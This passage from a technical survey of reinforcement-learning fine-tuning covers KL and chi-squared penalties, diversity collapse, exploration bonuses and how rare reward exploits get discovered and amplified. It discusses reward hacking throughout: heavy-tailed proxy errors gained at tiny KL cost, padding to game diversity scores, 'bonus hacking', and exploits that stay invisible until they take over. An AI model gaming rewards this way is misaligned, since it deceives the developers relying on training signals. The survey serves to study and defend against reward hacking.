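Between these cases, β determines which answer the policy favors. In one simulation, the better of two modes had a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.75, but the reference model gave the worse one a log probability 1.9 higher. The formula predicts a switch at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13, and the simulated policy did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

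This seems to contradict Korbak and colleagues, although both groups start from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that KL regularisation prevents collapse, because every action keeps a nonzero probability if the reference gives it one. That is correct, but the probability could be 10⁻⁴³, which is so small that no user will ever see the response. A strong penalty preserves the reference's variety, while a weak one loses most of it, so the disagreement is largely about how strong a penalty (β) developers use and how much variety they expect.

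GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. This is a greater loss of diversity than their theory predicts, since the optimum would have kept the starting model's ratio. A likely reason is that dropping the rarer answer entirely adds very little to the penalty. In the example of the two solutions, dropping the rarer one adds 0.105 nats of divergence from the starting model. At β = 0.04, that is a penalty of only 0.004 in reward, which chance variation in sampling could easily outweigh.

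*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another mechanism, which applies when the network can't represent p* exactly. Suppose training can reach only two policies. One always gives the common solution. The other keeps the 9:1 split but is wrong 1% of the time. The second policy is 0.18 nats closer to the reference, but the collapsed policy gets 0.01 more reward, so the collapsed policy scores higher on the KL-regularized objective whenever β is below about 0.055.

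GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards. Their method, MARA, picks the response with the highest reference probability among those above a quality threshold and uses it as an anchor z. Every other response y above the threshold gets the reward r(z) + β ln [q(z)/q(y)], which exactly offsets its rarity. In the example, the rarer solution would earn 1.088 at β = 0.04, and the optimal policy would split evenly between the two solutions. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs gave both answers about equally often.

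The results were less clear when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on creative questions. The best MARA version scored 1.60 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.17 for the untrained model. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose from about 4.0 to 4.6, but by one measure the answers varied in meaning only as much as GRPO's, and less than the untrained model's.

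MARA also removes a safeguard against flawed proxies. A response that passes the threshold only because the reward model overrates it gets the same boost for being rare, so at the optimum it is as likely as any good response.

### Forward and reverse KL

The usual penalty, KL(p ‖ q), is the reverse KL divergence, an average over the policy's responses. The forward KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), averages over the reference's responses. If a policy stops giving an answer that the reference gave 10% of the time and scales up all other answers proportionally, the reverse KL divergence is only 0.105 nats, while the forward one is infinite. This difference has led to the common view that reverse KL is "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", and that a forward penalty should preserve variety.

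GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, and that a penalty on the distance to a reference works differently. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

p(y) = β q(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded responses again keep their reference ratio, so the two correct solutions stay at 9:1. The forward penalty does protect low-scoring responses better. At β = 0.04, the policy still answers wrongly 3.6% of the time, whereas under the reverse penalty wrong answers practically disappear.

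By the same formula, the forward penalty protects much less against the one-in-a-million flaw. The flawed response takes half of the probability once its lead reaches about 2β, instead of 13.8β, and this threshold stays the same however rare the response is. The penalty rises when the model drops responses that the reference often produces, but adding a new response adds almost nothing to it by itself. Consistent with this, *SAGE* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to weaken or replace the reverse penalty can improve pass@k but often lead to reward hacking or lower accuracy on single attempts.

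Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide the main experimental evidence for forward KL in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries and tested it on Bird, the benchmark family it trained on; Spider, another query benchmark; and mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within 16 attempts on the query benchmarks and within between 8 and 64 attempts in mathematics.

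| Training | Bird | Spider | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

The two penalties perform equally well on Bird. They differ on tasks unlike the training data, where reverse KL did no better than no penalty, and in mathematics did worse. However, the two methods differ in more than the direction of the divergence. The forward method applies its penalty only to questions that the starting model already answered correctly in at least six of eight attempts. On those questions, it trains the policy to keep reproducing the starting model's correct answers. Some of the benefit may come from this rehearsal and from the lack of a penalty on harder questions.

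Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame reverse KL. Their method assigns each response in a sampled group a target share proportional to e^(r/α), where r is the reward and α is a temperature, and pushes the policy's relative probabilities towards those shares. On hard optimisation problems such as finding short routes, its solutions reached 43.9% of a standard solver's quality, against 40.1% for GRPO, with invalid solutions counted as zero. This is weak evidence about the direction of KL, because the method minimises a squared error, not forward KL. The method can also spread probability only over responses that the policy already samples. Li and colleagues report lower entropy than with GRPO, so the better solutions did not come from a more spread-out policy.

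Reverse KL also has theoretical support. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) model a network's old and new skills as two Gaussian clusters. Minimising forward KL on data from the new task drives the old cluster's weight to zero, while minimising reverse KL towards a target that contains both clusters keeps the old one. They measure forward KL towards data without the old skill, whereas Li, Zhou and colleagues measure it towards the starting model, which has that skill. Both results can be true because forward KL, a mass-covering objective, makes the model cover whatever its target contains.

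It is also often unclear which divergence an experiment penalised. GRPO estimates the reverse KL at each token as u − 1 − ln u, where u is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. The estimate is correct on average, but its gradient is not, because the calculation leaves out how changing the weights changes which tokens the policy samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) conclude that GRPO therefore doesn't optimise its intended objective, and GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have been estimating forward KL by accident. When Shah and colleagues subtracted the plain log ratio, −ln u, from the reward, the gradient was correct on average, and the trained models did better on mathematics and on science questions outside their training. Subtracting GRPO's estimate from the reward instead made training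 collapse.

### Errors with heavy tails

All the penalties so far rely on the assumption that a policy must move some distance from the reference to exploit the proxy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this is true depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. They write the proxy reward as the true reward, which they call utility, plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Gaussian errors are light-tailed.

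If utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected utility of the optimal policy without bound. For example, if both are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the factor e^(r/β) splits into one part for utility and one for error. Each average rises by 1/β, so halving β doubles the gain in utility.

Heavy-tailed errors allow a policy to gain proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy can raise the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 0.5% and otherwise behave like the reference. Its average proxy reward then rises by about 5 or more, with a KL divergence of 0.07 nats. Using errors above a million, it can gain at least as much by producing them in only five of every million responses, with a KL divergence of just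 0.00014 nats. Utility hardly changes, because the policy acts like the reference nearly all the time. With an exponential tail, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 5 nats at either threshold.

In the heavy-tailed case, the sum Z is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no optimum. Kwa and colleagues stress that the harmful policies exist but training may not find them, and that a bounded reward function rules them out.

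They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly Gaussian, as did the smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Only Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. If the Llama model produced the best one 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the starting model would be 13 nats, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02.

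These reward models therefore seem light-tailed, though the tests measured scores, not errors. This makes heavy tails an unlikely cause of the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues recorded, where a KL penalty helped no more than early stopping did. A more likely cause is that error and utility are not independent, as the result assumes. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice. In the earlier example of a reward model that keeps rewarding length, the error is 0.2x², so it grows as training increases x, and utility falls even though the error is light-tailed.

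### Chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in ordinary behaviour. In traffic control, for instance, higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations a base policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy brings the true reward below the base policy's level.

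This definition leads to a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y)² / q(y) − 1

Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let ρ be their correlation. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from q to p can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), so

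true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)] / ρ

With a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the guaranteed rise falls to 0.07. Unlike the result of Kwa and colleagues for light tails, this bound doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward.

KL divergence gives no such bound, because it grows only with the logarithm of p/q. The jump from one in a million to 10% adds just 1.1 nats to the KL divergence but about 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence. The optimum under a chi-squared penalty is q(y) × [1 + (r(y) − c)/(2β)], or zero where this is negative, with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Probability therefore rises linearly with reward instead of exponentially. The next table shows how much higher a flawed response's reward must be than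 every other response's before it gets half of the probability.

| Penalty | Reference probability of one in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 2β | 2β |
| Reverse KL | 13.8β | 20.7β |
| Chi-squared | about 1,000,000β | about 1,000,000,000β |

The three divergences have different scales, so the same β is not equally strict in each row. The growth from one column to the next doesn't depend on scale. None of the penalties evens out the probabilities of the two correct solutions, because p/q depends only on the reward in all three formulas.

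For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. The usual penalty compares the actions two policies would choose in the same situation, but a driver who makes one different turn can spend the rest of the journey on other roads. The researchers therefore compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They estimate the divergence between these measures with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

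They tested this on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model trained on human feedback. In every environment, penalising changes in occupancy measures gave a higher true reward than penalising changes in actions. Chi-squared penalties were also less sensitive than KL penalties to the choice of β, and often reached a higher true reward. But they penalise a rare response that really is better just as they penalise a flawed one, so a strict chi-squared penalty mostly limits training to improving on what the base policy already does fairly often.

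## How training loses variety, and attempts to reward it

The best policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's ratio of probabilities between two answers with equal reward, but real training runs usually end with less variety than that. Most of this loss of variety happens before the policy reaches the optimum, because of how each update divides credit among answers.

### How reinforcing successes narrows a policy

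In the earlier maths problem, the common solution has a probability of 0.09 and the rarer one 0.01. Suppose the model otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. In a group of eight samples, the common solution appears at least once 53% of the time and the rarer one 8% of the time. Most groups with a success therefore contain the common solution but not the rarer one, so the update reinforces only the common solution.

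Larger groups do not remove the effect. A network gives every possible output a number called a logit, and each output's probability is proportional to e^logit. Under the policy gradient, the method that underlies both PPO and GRPO, the average change in a response's logit is

change in logit = η × p × A

where η is the learning rate, p is the response's current probability and A is its advantage. The two solutions have the same advantage, but the common one is nine times as probable, so its logit at first rises nine times as fast. If we apply this rule without a KL penalty until the model is right 99% of the time, the common solution ends at 98.6% and the rarer one at 0.4%. The rarer solution does gain at first, reaching about 2% as the wrong answer loses ground, and then it declines. The ratio between the two goes from 9:1 to about 240:1, although they always earned the same reward.

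Meanwhile, in more and more groups, every sample gets the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from them. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, all eight samples are correct in 66% of groups, and if it solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight fail in 92% of groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a narrower policy finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower set of behaviours. Training can even teach a model to explore too little, which lets it avoid a later update that its developers intended.

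A common safeguard in these algorithms also works against rare responses. PPO and GRPO stop pushing up a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value at sampling. A token that starts at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, while one that starts at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it.

### Whether accuracy has to cost entropy

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of variety in 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and programming, usually without a KL penalty, and recorded the average entropy of the next token. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 steps. Entropy then fell slowly towards zero and performance levelled off.

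One formula fitted all their runs:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

R is performance on held-out problems, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy is 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1, and 50% at zero. The last figure, b − a, is the ceiling, which the model has nearly reached at an entropy of 0.1. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve. Cui and colleagues concluded that a policy gains performance by losing entropy and stops improving when it has none left to lose.

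They also worked out what makes entropy fall. For a small policy-gradient step,

change in H ≈ −η × Cov(log p, p × A)

where the covariance runs over the possible outputs. Entropy falls when the outputs that the model already favours are also the ones with high advantages, and it rises when a rare output does well. Both happen in the example of the two solutions. Entropy climbs from 0.36 nats to nearly 0.8 while the dominant wrong answer loses probability, then drops below 0.1 as the common solution takes over. In a real run on Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout, and it was larger on easy prompts, where the model's favourite answers are usually right.

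A tiny share of tokens accounted for much of the covariance. At the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues therefore tried limiting updates only on high-covariance tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a random few of them out of the update, and KL-Cov adds a penalty when the probabilities of the highest-ranking ones move away from those under the policy that generated the samples. The table compares average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. "Higher clip limit" refers to GRPO with the limit on the increase in a token's probability raised from 1.2 to 1.28 times.

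| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Higher clip limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Once entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. Simpler remedies did worse. Adding an entropy bonus to the objective had little effect when the bonus was small and made entropy explode when it was large. One intermediate bonus held entropy steady but didn't improve accuracy. A KL penalty towards the reference model also held entropy steady but lowered accuracy. Sampling at a higher temperature during training makes unlikely tokens more likely, but this only postpones the collapse in entropy, according to earlier work reviewed in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

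In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can become more accurate without losing entropy. They measured the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics before their training began, and used that value as a threshold. Whenever entropy fell below the threshold, an entropy bonus switched on and grew at each step, then shrank once entropy had recovered. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then came back and fluctuated around its starting value. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose and ended higher than in an ordinary run, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off.

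The two studies suggest that falling entropy is mostly a side effect of how models normally improve. Without intervention, the same updates raise accuracy and concentrate the policy, so a curve relating accuracy to entropy fits well. But the curve does not set a limit on what training can achieve, because Jin and colleagues raised accuracy without reducing entropy, and KL-Cov got better results at higher entropy. Cui and colleagues caution that their formula may not be universal, since researchers using other models or data had seen different patterns.

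It is harder to say how much the collapse contributes to the later plateau. The run with controlled entropy ended higher, which suggests the collapse plays some part. But Cui and colleagues held entropy steady with a plain bonus and saw no improvement, so keeping entropy up is not enough. The evidence from Jin and colleagues is also narrow, since they used one model and plotted accuracy over time on a competition with only 30 problems.

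The correlations between entropy and performance are just as mixed across benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy always rose with entropy, and −1 that it always fell. The correlations were between −0.15 and 0.42 for average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, and −0.89 for a programming benchmark. Pass@64, which measures whether at least one of 64 attempts is correct, correlated positively with entropy on all five mathematics benchmarks, at between 0.13 and 0.59. This would make sense if entropy matters more for finding at least one good answer among many than for getting a single answer right.

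*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that when a model trains on random rewards without the clipping limit, its entropy can rise or fall depending on how uneven its probabilities were initially. In this setting, entropy can rise while performance on held-out problems improves.

### Which uncertainty disappears

Part of the trouble is that a single entropy figure mixes useful variety with plain confusion. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate the two with an exact identity. If a checker accepts a response with probability s, the entropy of whole responses is

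H = h(s) + s × H(accepted) + (1 − s) × H(rejected)

where h(s) is the uncertainty about whether the response will pass, and the other two entropies describe the variety within the accepted and rejected responses.

Suppose a model is right half the time, choosing evenly between two correct solutions, and otherwise picks evenly among 100 wrong answers. Its entropy is 3.34 nats, of which 0.69 comes from whether the answer is right, 0.35 from the choice of solution, and 2.30 from the choice of wrong answer. If training removes every error and keeps both solutions, entropy falls to 0.69. If training instead removes one solution and leaves accuracy unchanged, entropy falls only to 3.00. A developer who tracks only total entropy would therefore worry more about the first model, even though only the second lost a correct solution.

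Yu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six different objectives. The objectives ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy. One objective drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet its models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in a standard mathematics test. In all 12 trained models, failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones, so we should expect some loss of entropy as a model makes fewer errors. However, training seems to reduce the range of correct methods as well as the number of errors, since every trained model for which the researchers could measure that range had lost some of it.

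Their results also weaken the case for Clip-Cov as a general remedy. It gave the best average accuracy at 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. As it fell, responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the model stopped giving answers in the required format. Each objective had only one run per model size, so the collapse may have been bad luck.

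### Whether training narrows what a model can solve

A narrower policy may lose the ability to solve some problems, and pass@k for large k can reveal the loss. Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average score rises from 10% to 45% with one attempt per problem, but falls from 99.9% to 50% with 64 attempts.

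Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in mathematics for models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the untrained models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart.

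Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since a model that gives more varied answers will sometimes hit the right one by accident. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems. On the hardest questions in a set of school mathematics problems, the untrained model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 it answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing does not explain those successes.

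They also found that the untrained models could plausibly have written the trained models' reasoning. They concluded that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't add new ones. DeepSeek's researchers had drawn much the same conclusion from their own pass@k results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

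One reply is that the training runs were too short, and Yue and colleagues name continued scaling as a possible way forward. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems, going through the full set 20 times. Repeating the problems from the 5th pass to the 20th raised the model's average accuracy on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and lowered its pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Longer training on new and harder problems could still turn out differently, because the model would keep meeting problems that it cannot yet solve.

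Chen and colleagues argue that pass@256 falls because of training on problems that were already solved. A problem with success probability p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one of eight samples is correct and we take p to be 1/8, pass@256 differs from 1 by about one part in 10¹⁵, so further training can't noticeably improve it. Updates on that problem can still shift probability onto fewer of its solutions, and this narrowing spreads to other problems. Judged by pass@256, only problems where all eight samples failed are worth training on.

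The argument is slightly oversimplified, because one success in eight attempts doesn't establish that p is 1/8. A problem with p = 0.001 produces at least one success in eight attempts about 0.8% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 23%. Chen and colleagues allow for this by averaging over all the values of p that fit the observed successes. After this averaging, a problem with no successes has about 33 times as much room for improvement in pass@256 as a problem with one.

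They tested the argument by training on one kind of problem at a time. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's level on the harder benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes could lower it. The model can learn from a group of failures here because each wrong answer gets a reward of −1, regardless of how the rest of the group scored. The update makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and everything else the model might write slightly more likely.

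They also tracked the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made some of these solvable, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. This part of the evidence is weaker, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a solvable problem can look unsolvable.

Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by how much room for improvement it has left. With their settings, a problem with no successes in eight attempts gets a weight of 6, a problem with one success gets about 2, and a problem with four or more gets 0. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within 256 attempts. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient.

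| Benchmark | Starting model | REINFORCE | Boundary gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

On the first three benchmarks, gating mostly prevents the loss rather than extending what the model can solve. The gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30. Besides adding the gate, the method gives successes only 0.3 times the weight they have in REINFORCE, and that change alone reached 77.9% on MinervaMath. Gating was also less accurate than GRPO on single attempts at MATH-500, scoring 75.6% compared with 77.5%.

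The measurements by Yue and colleagues are sound, but they don't show that training adds nothing new. The total can fall even when there are gains on some problems, if the losses on others are larger. It is still unclear how large the gains could be, because Chen and colleagues used one training set and models of one size.

### Exploring over time and varying within a batch

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, looked for the same loss in the training data itself. They treated a whole training run as one long series of samples and counted how many training questions the changing policy had ever solved. They compared this with how many the frozen starting model solved in the same number of samples. The policy in training was ahead at first, but eventually it had solved fewer questions than the frozen model.

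This should not happen if questions are independent. GRPO gets no signal from a question the model has never solved, so the model's behaviour on that question should not change, and it should do at least as well as the starting model. Yet the trained model also gave fewer different answers to the unsolved questions. Song and colleagues infer that narrowing on solved questions spreads to unsolved ones. The same network answers both, so what it learns on one kind of question affects its answers to the other.

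Counting whole responses would be hopeless, because a model almost never writes the same long text twice. Final answers are far fewer. Even with a large number of samples, the starting models gave fewer than 50 different answers to a question on average. That made it practical to bring in a classical idea from bandits, a bonus for options the learner has rarely tried. If the model has given answer a to question x a total of N times during training, the bonus is

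bonus = min{1, √(1/N)}

A new answer earns a bonus of 1, an answer on its fourth appearance earns 0.5, and one on its hundredth earns 0.1. Song and colleagues call this historical exploration, because the bonus depends on everything the model has tried so far.

The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test results. Pulling a slot machine a second time is useful because the payout is random, but an answer to a maths question is either right or wrong, so the bonus keeps rewarding wrong answers after there is nothing more to learn from them. The researchers got better results by subtracting a constant from the bonus. A constant of 0.5 raises the reward for answers that have appeared fewer than four times and lowers it for those that have appeared more than four times. They also switched the bonus off when every answer in a group was correct,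 since it would otherwise discourage correct answers.

Batch exploration ignores the past and penalises repetition within the current group of n samples:

bonus for response i = −(1/n) × (number of other responses in the group with the same answer)

If five responses in a group of eight give the same answer, each of the five receives a penalty of 4/8, or 0.5, while a response whose answer appears only once receives no penalty.

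Each kind of exploration can happen without the other. A model could earn the historical bonus by giving the same rarely tried answer eight times in one group, then moving on to another rare answer in the next. It would explore widely over time even though the answers within each group were identical. A model could also avoid the batch penalty by giving the same eight different answers in every round, without ever trying anything new. Developers can measure this difference between exploration and diversity.

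In the experiments, the two bonuses differed less than these extreme cases suggest. Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and both kinds of bonus generally beat GRPO on tests of up to 32 attempts. The historical bonus with a constant solved more questions during training and usually gave the best test results overall. The batch penalty was better at preserving pass@k for large k at the end of training. The next table gives the Qwen model's average number of different answers in a group of eight.

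| Training | Solved questions | Unsolved questions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 |
| Historical bonus with a constant | 2.27 | 4.86 |
| Batch penalty | 2.28 | 5.39 |

The batch penalty added variety on questions the model had not yet found the answer to, and barely changed variety on the rest. A developer would want roughly this result, although 0.6 extra answers per group is a modest gain.

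A theoretical result in the same work shows why these bonuses can help and what they depend on. In its setup, each line of reasoning is an arm of a bandit and each final answer is an outcome, with far fewer outcomes than arms. Regret can grow with the number of arms unless learning about one arm also reveals something about others that lead to the same outcome, in which case regret depends on the number of outcomes instead. Learning carries over in this way to some extent in language models because the same weights produce all their reasoning, which is also why the loss of variety spreads.

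Song and colleagues left the tokens of the final answer out of the update, so that the bonus could change only the reasoning before it. They describe this as a way to prevent "bonus hacking". Without it, a model could earn the bonus by keeping its reasoning the same and writing a different number at the end.

### A diversity score is a second proxy

Final answers are easy to compare only when a program can check whether they are equivalent. For a story or a piece of advice, developers need another way to measure how different two responses are. Most measures use an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embeddings may not reflect the differences that matter, and even when they do, the formula that turns them into a score can reward the wrong thing.

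The simplest formula for variety averages the distances between all pairs of responses. Suppose a model writes four responses, and distance is one minus the similarity of two embeddings. If the responses are two pairs of duplicates, with a similarity of 0 between responses from different pairs, the average distance is 0.67. If all four differ, with a similarity of 0.5 between any two, the average is 0.5. The formula therefore gives a higher score to two ideas written twice than to four related but distinct ideas.

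In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use a determinant instead. They arrange the similarities between k responses in a table L, with ones on the diagonal, and score the group by det(L). This is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span, and it is zero if any two responses coincide. In the example, the two repeated ideas score 0 and the four distinct ones score 0.31. For two responses with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c².

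Their method, DQO, adds the logarithm of this score to the ordinary reward:

objective = sum of the k rewards + α × log det(L) − β × KL divergence

The weight α sets how much variety counts relative to quality. Because the logarithm of det(L) goes to minus infinity when two responses coincide, training uses det(L + I) instead, where I is the identity matrix. Each response then gets credit for the variety it adds, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the group's score with that response to its score without it. This credit is always between 0 and log(1 + k).

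Chen and colleagues tested the formulas by asking each version of a model 100 times to recommend a city to visit. After training on the reward alone, the model tended to name the same city. After training with average distance as the diversity score, two cities dominated. Training with the determinant gave the most varied list. The average-distance run is a small, clear example of overoptimising a diversity score, because the model learned the easiest way to make the average distance large and the result was hardly more useful than before.

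The determinant avoids that flaw, but it is still a proxy, because it credits a response for being different whether or not the response is good. Suppose three of four responses are identical and correct, and the fourth is wrong and unrelated to them. Each of the three gets a credit of 0.29α, and the fourth gets 0.69α. If a correct response also gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, an α above about 2.5 gives the wrong response the highest total reward in the group.

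A smaller α does not solve the problem, because a model can appear diverse without losing any reward. A program that grades maths problems typically checks only the final answer, so if the model solves the problem and then adds irrelevant text, the embedding changes but the reward does not. Chen and colleagues report reward hacking when they used only this kind of outcome reward on reasoning tasks, and they switched to a reward model that scores the quality of the whole response. A reward model can penalize irrelevant text, but its errors tend to be largest on unusual text, which the diversity term encourages.

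Another safeguard is to give the diversity bonus only to responses that pass the correctness check. In the group of four, the unrelated wrong answer would then receive no reward, however unusual it was, and developers would not have to set α so carefully. This works well against variety among wrong answers but doesn't prevent padding, since a correct answer followed by irrelevant text is still correct.

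Rewarding variety also makes the checker's accuracy more important. Suppose a problem has three sound methods, and the checker also accepts dozens of flawed arguments that happen to reach the right number. An ordinary reward gives all of them the same score. With a bonus for being different, the flawed arguments score higher than the sound ones whenever they are less alike, and there are usually more flawed arguments than sound ones. The bonus would then train the policy to produce many different flawed arguments that the checker accepts, much as MARA makes an overrated response as likely as a good one.

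These mistakes may be most common on difficult problems, where exploration can help most. When Yue and colleagues read correct answers to the hardest competition problems in their test, they found no sound reasoning for one of the six clear cases from the untrained model and two of the six from the trained one. The samples are small, but the rates were lower on the easier school problems, at one in 25 for the untrained model and two in 25 for the trained one.

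## How exploration finds flaws in the reward and training fixes them in place

An exploit is a response that scores well because of a flaw in the reward. It becomes common in two stages, which need separate calculations. The checker can only reward responses the policy has written, so the policy first has to produce the exploit, often by chance. The update then has to make it more probable.

### The chance of finding an exploit

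Researchers call one complete attempt at a task a rollout, because the model may run programs and read files before it answers. If each rollout has probability p of containing a given exploit, at least one of N rollouts contains it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

A run with 1,024 rollouts per step makes 102,400 attempts in 100 steps. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout has about a 10% chance of turning up in those attempts, and one that is ten times as likely per rollout has about a 64% chance. Training for ten times as long has the same effect as making the exploit ten times as likely. Inspecting the starting model is a weak safeguard, because a developer who ran 5,000 test rollouts would have only a 5% chance of seeing the more likely exploit.

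The formula also applies to rare honest solutions, and anything that makes unusual responses more frequent, such as a diversity bonus, can speed up the discovery of both exploits and honest solutions. But an exploit may have more chances to appear. If each step covers 64 problems with 16 rollouts each, an exploit that works on every problem has 1,024 chances per step, while the solution to one particular problem has 16, and only in steps that include that problem.

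### What one success does to the policy

If one rollout in a GRPO group of n earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 1/n and the standard deviation is √(n − 1)/n. The advantage of the lone success is

(1 − 1/n) / (√(n − 1)/n) = √(n − 1)

For a group of 16, this is √15, or about 3.9, and each failure gets −0.26. The size of the update depends on how well the honest attempts score. The table shows a group with one successful exploit and 15 honest attempts.

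| Honest attempts that succeed | Advantage of the exploit | Average advantage of the honest attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 15 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 7 of 15 | 1.00 | −0.07 |
| 15 of 15 | 0 | 0 |

The exploit gains nothing on a problem that the model always solves, but on one that it never solves, the exploit is the only success and gets a large update. A lone honest solution to the same problem would get the same update, which is why developers want exploration on hard problems. Whether more exploration helps therefore depends on whether the rare responses that pass are mostly honest, and on how far honest solutions and exploits each carry over to other problems.

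Repeated updates can make an exploit seem to take over suddenly. Suppose the exploit starts with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout, and each success makes it ten times as likely on every problem. With 1,024 rollouts per step, the average wait is about 980 steps for the first success, 98 for the second, 10 for the third and one for the fourth. About nine tenths of the total wait comes before the first success, when the run shows no sign of the exploit.

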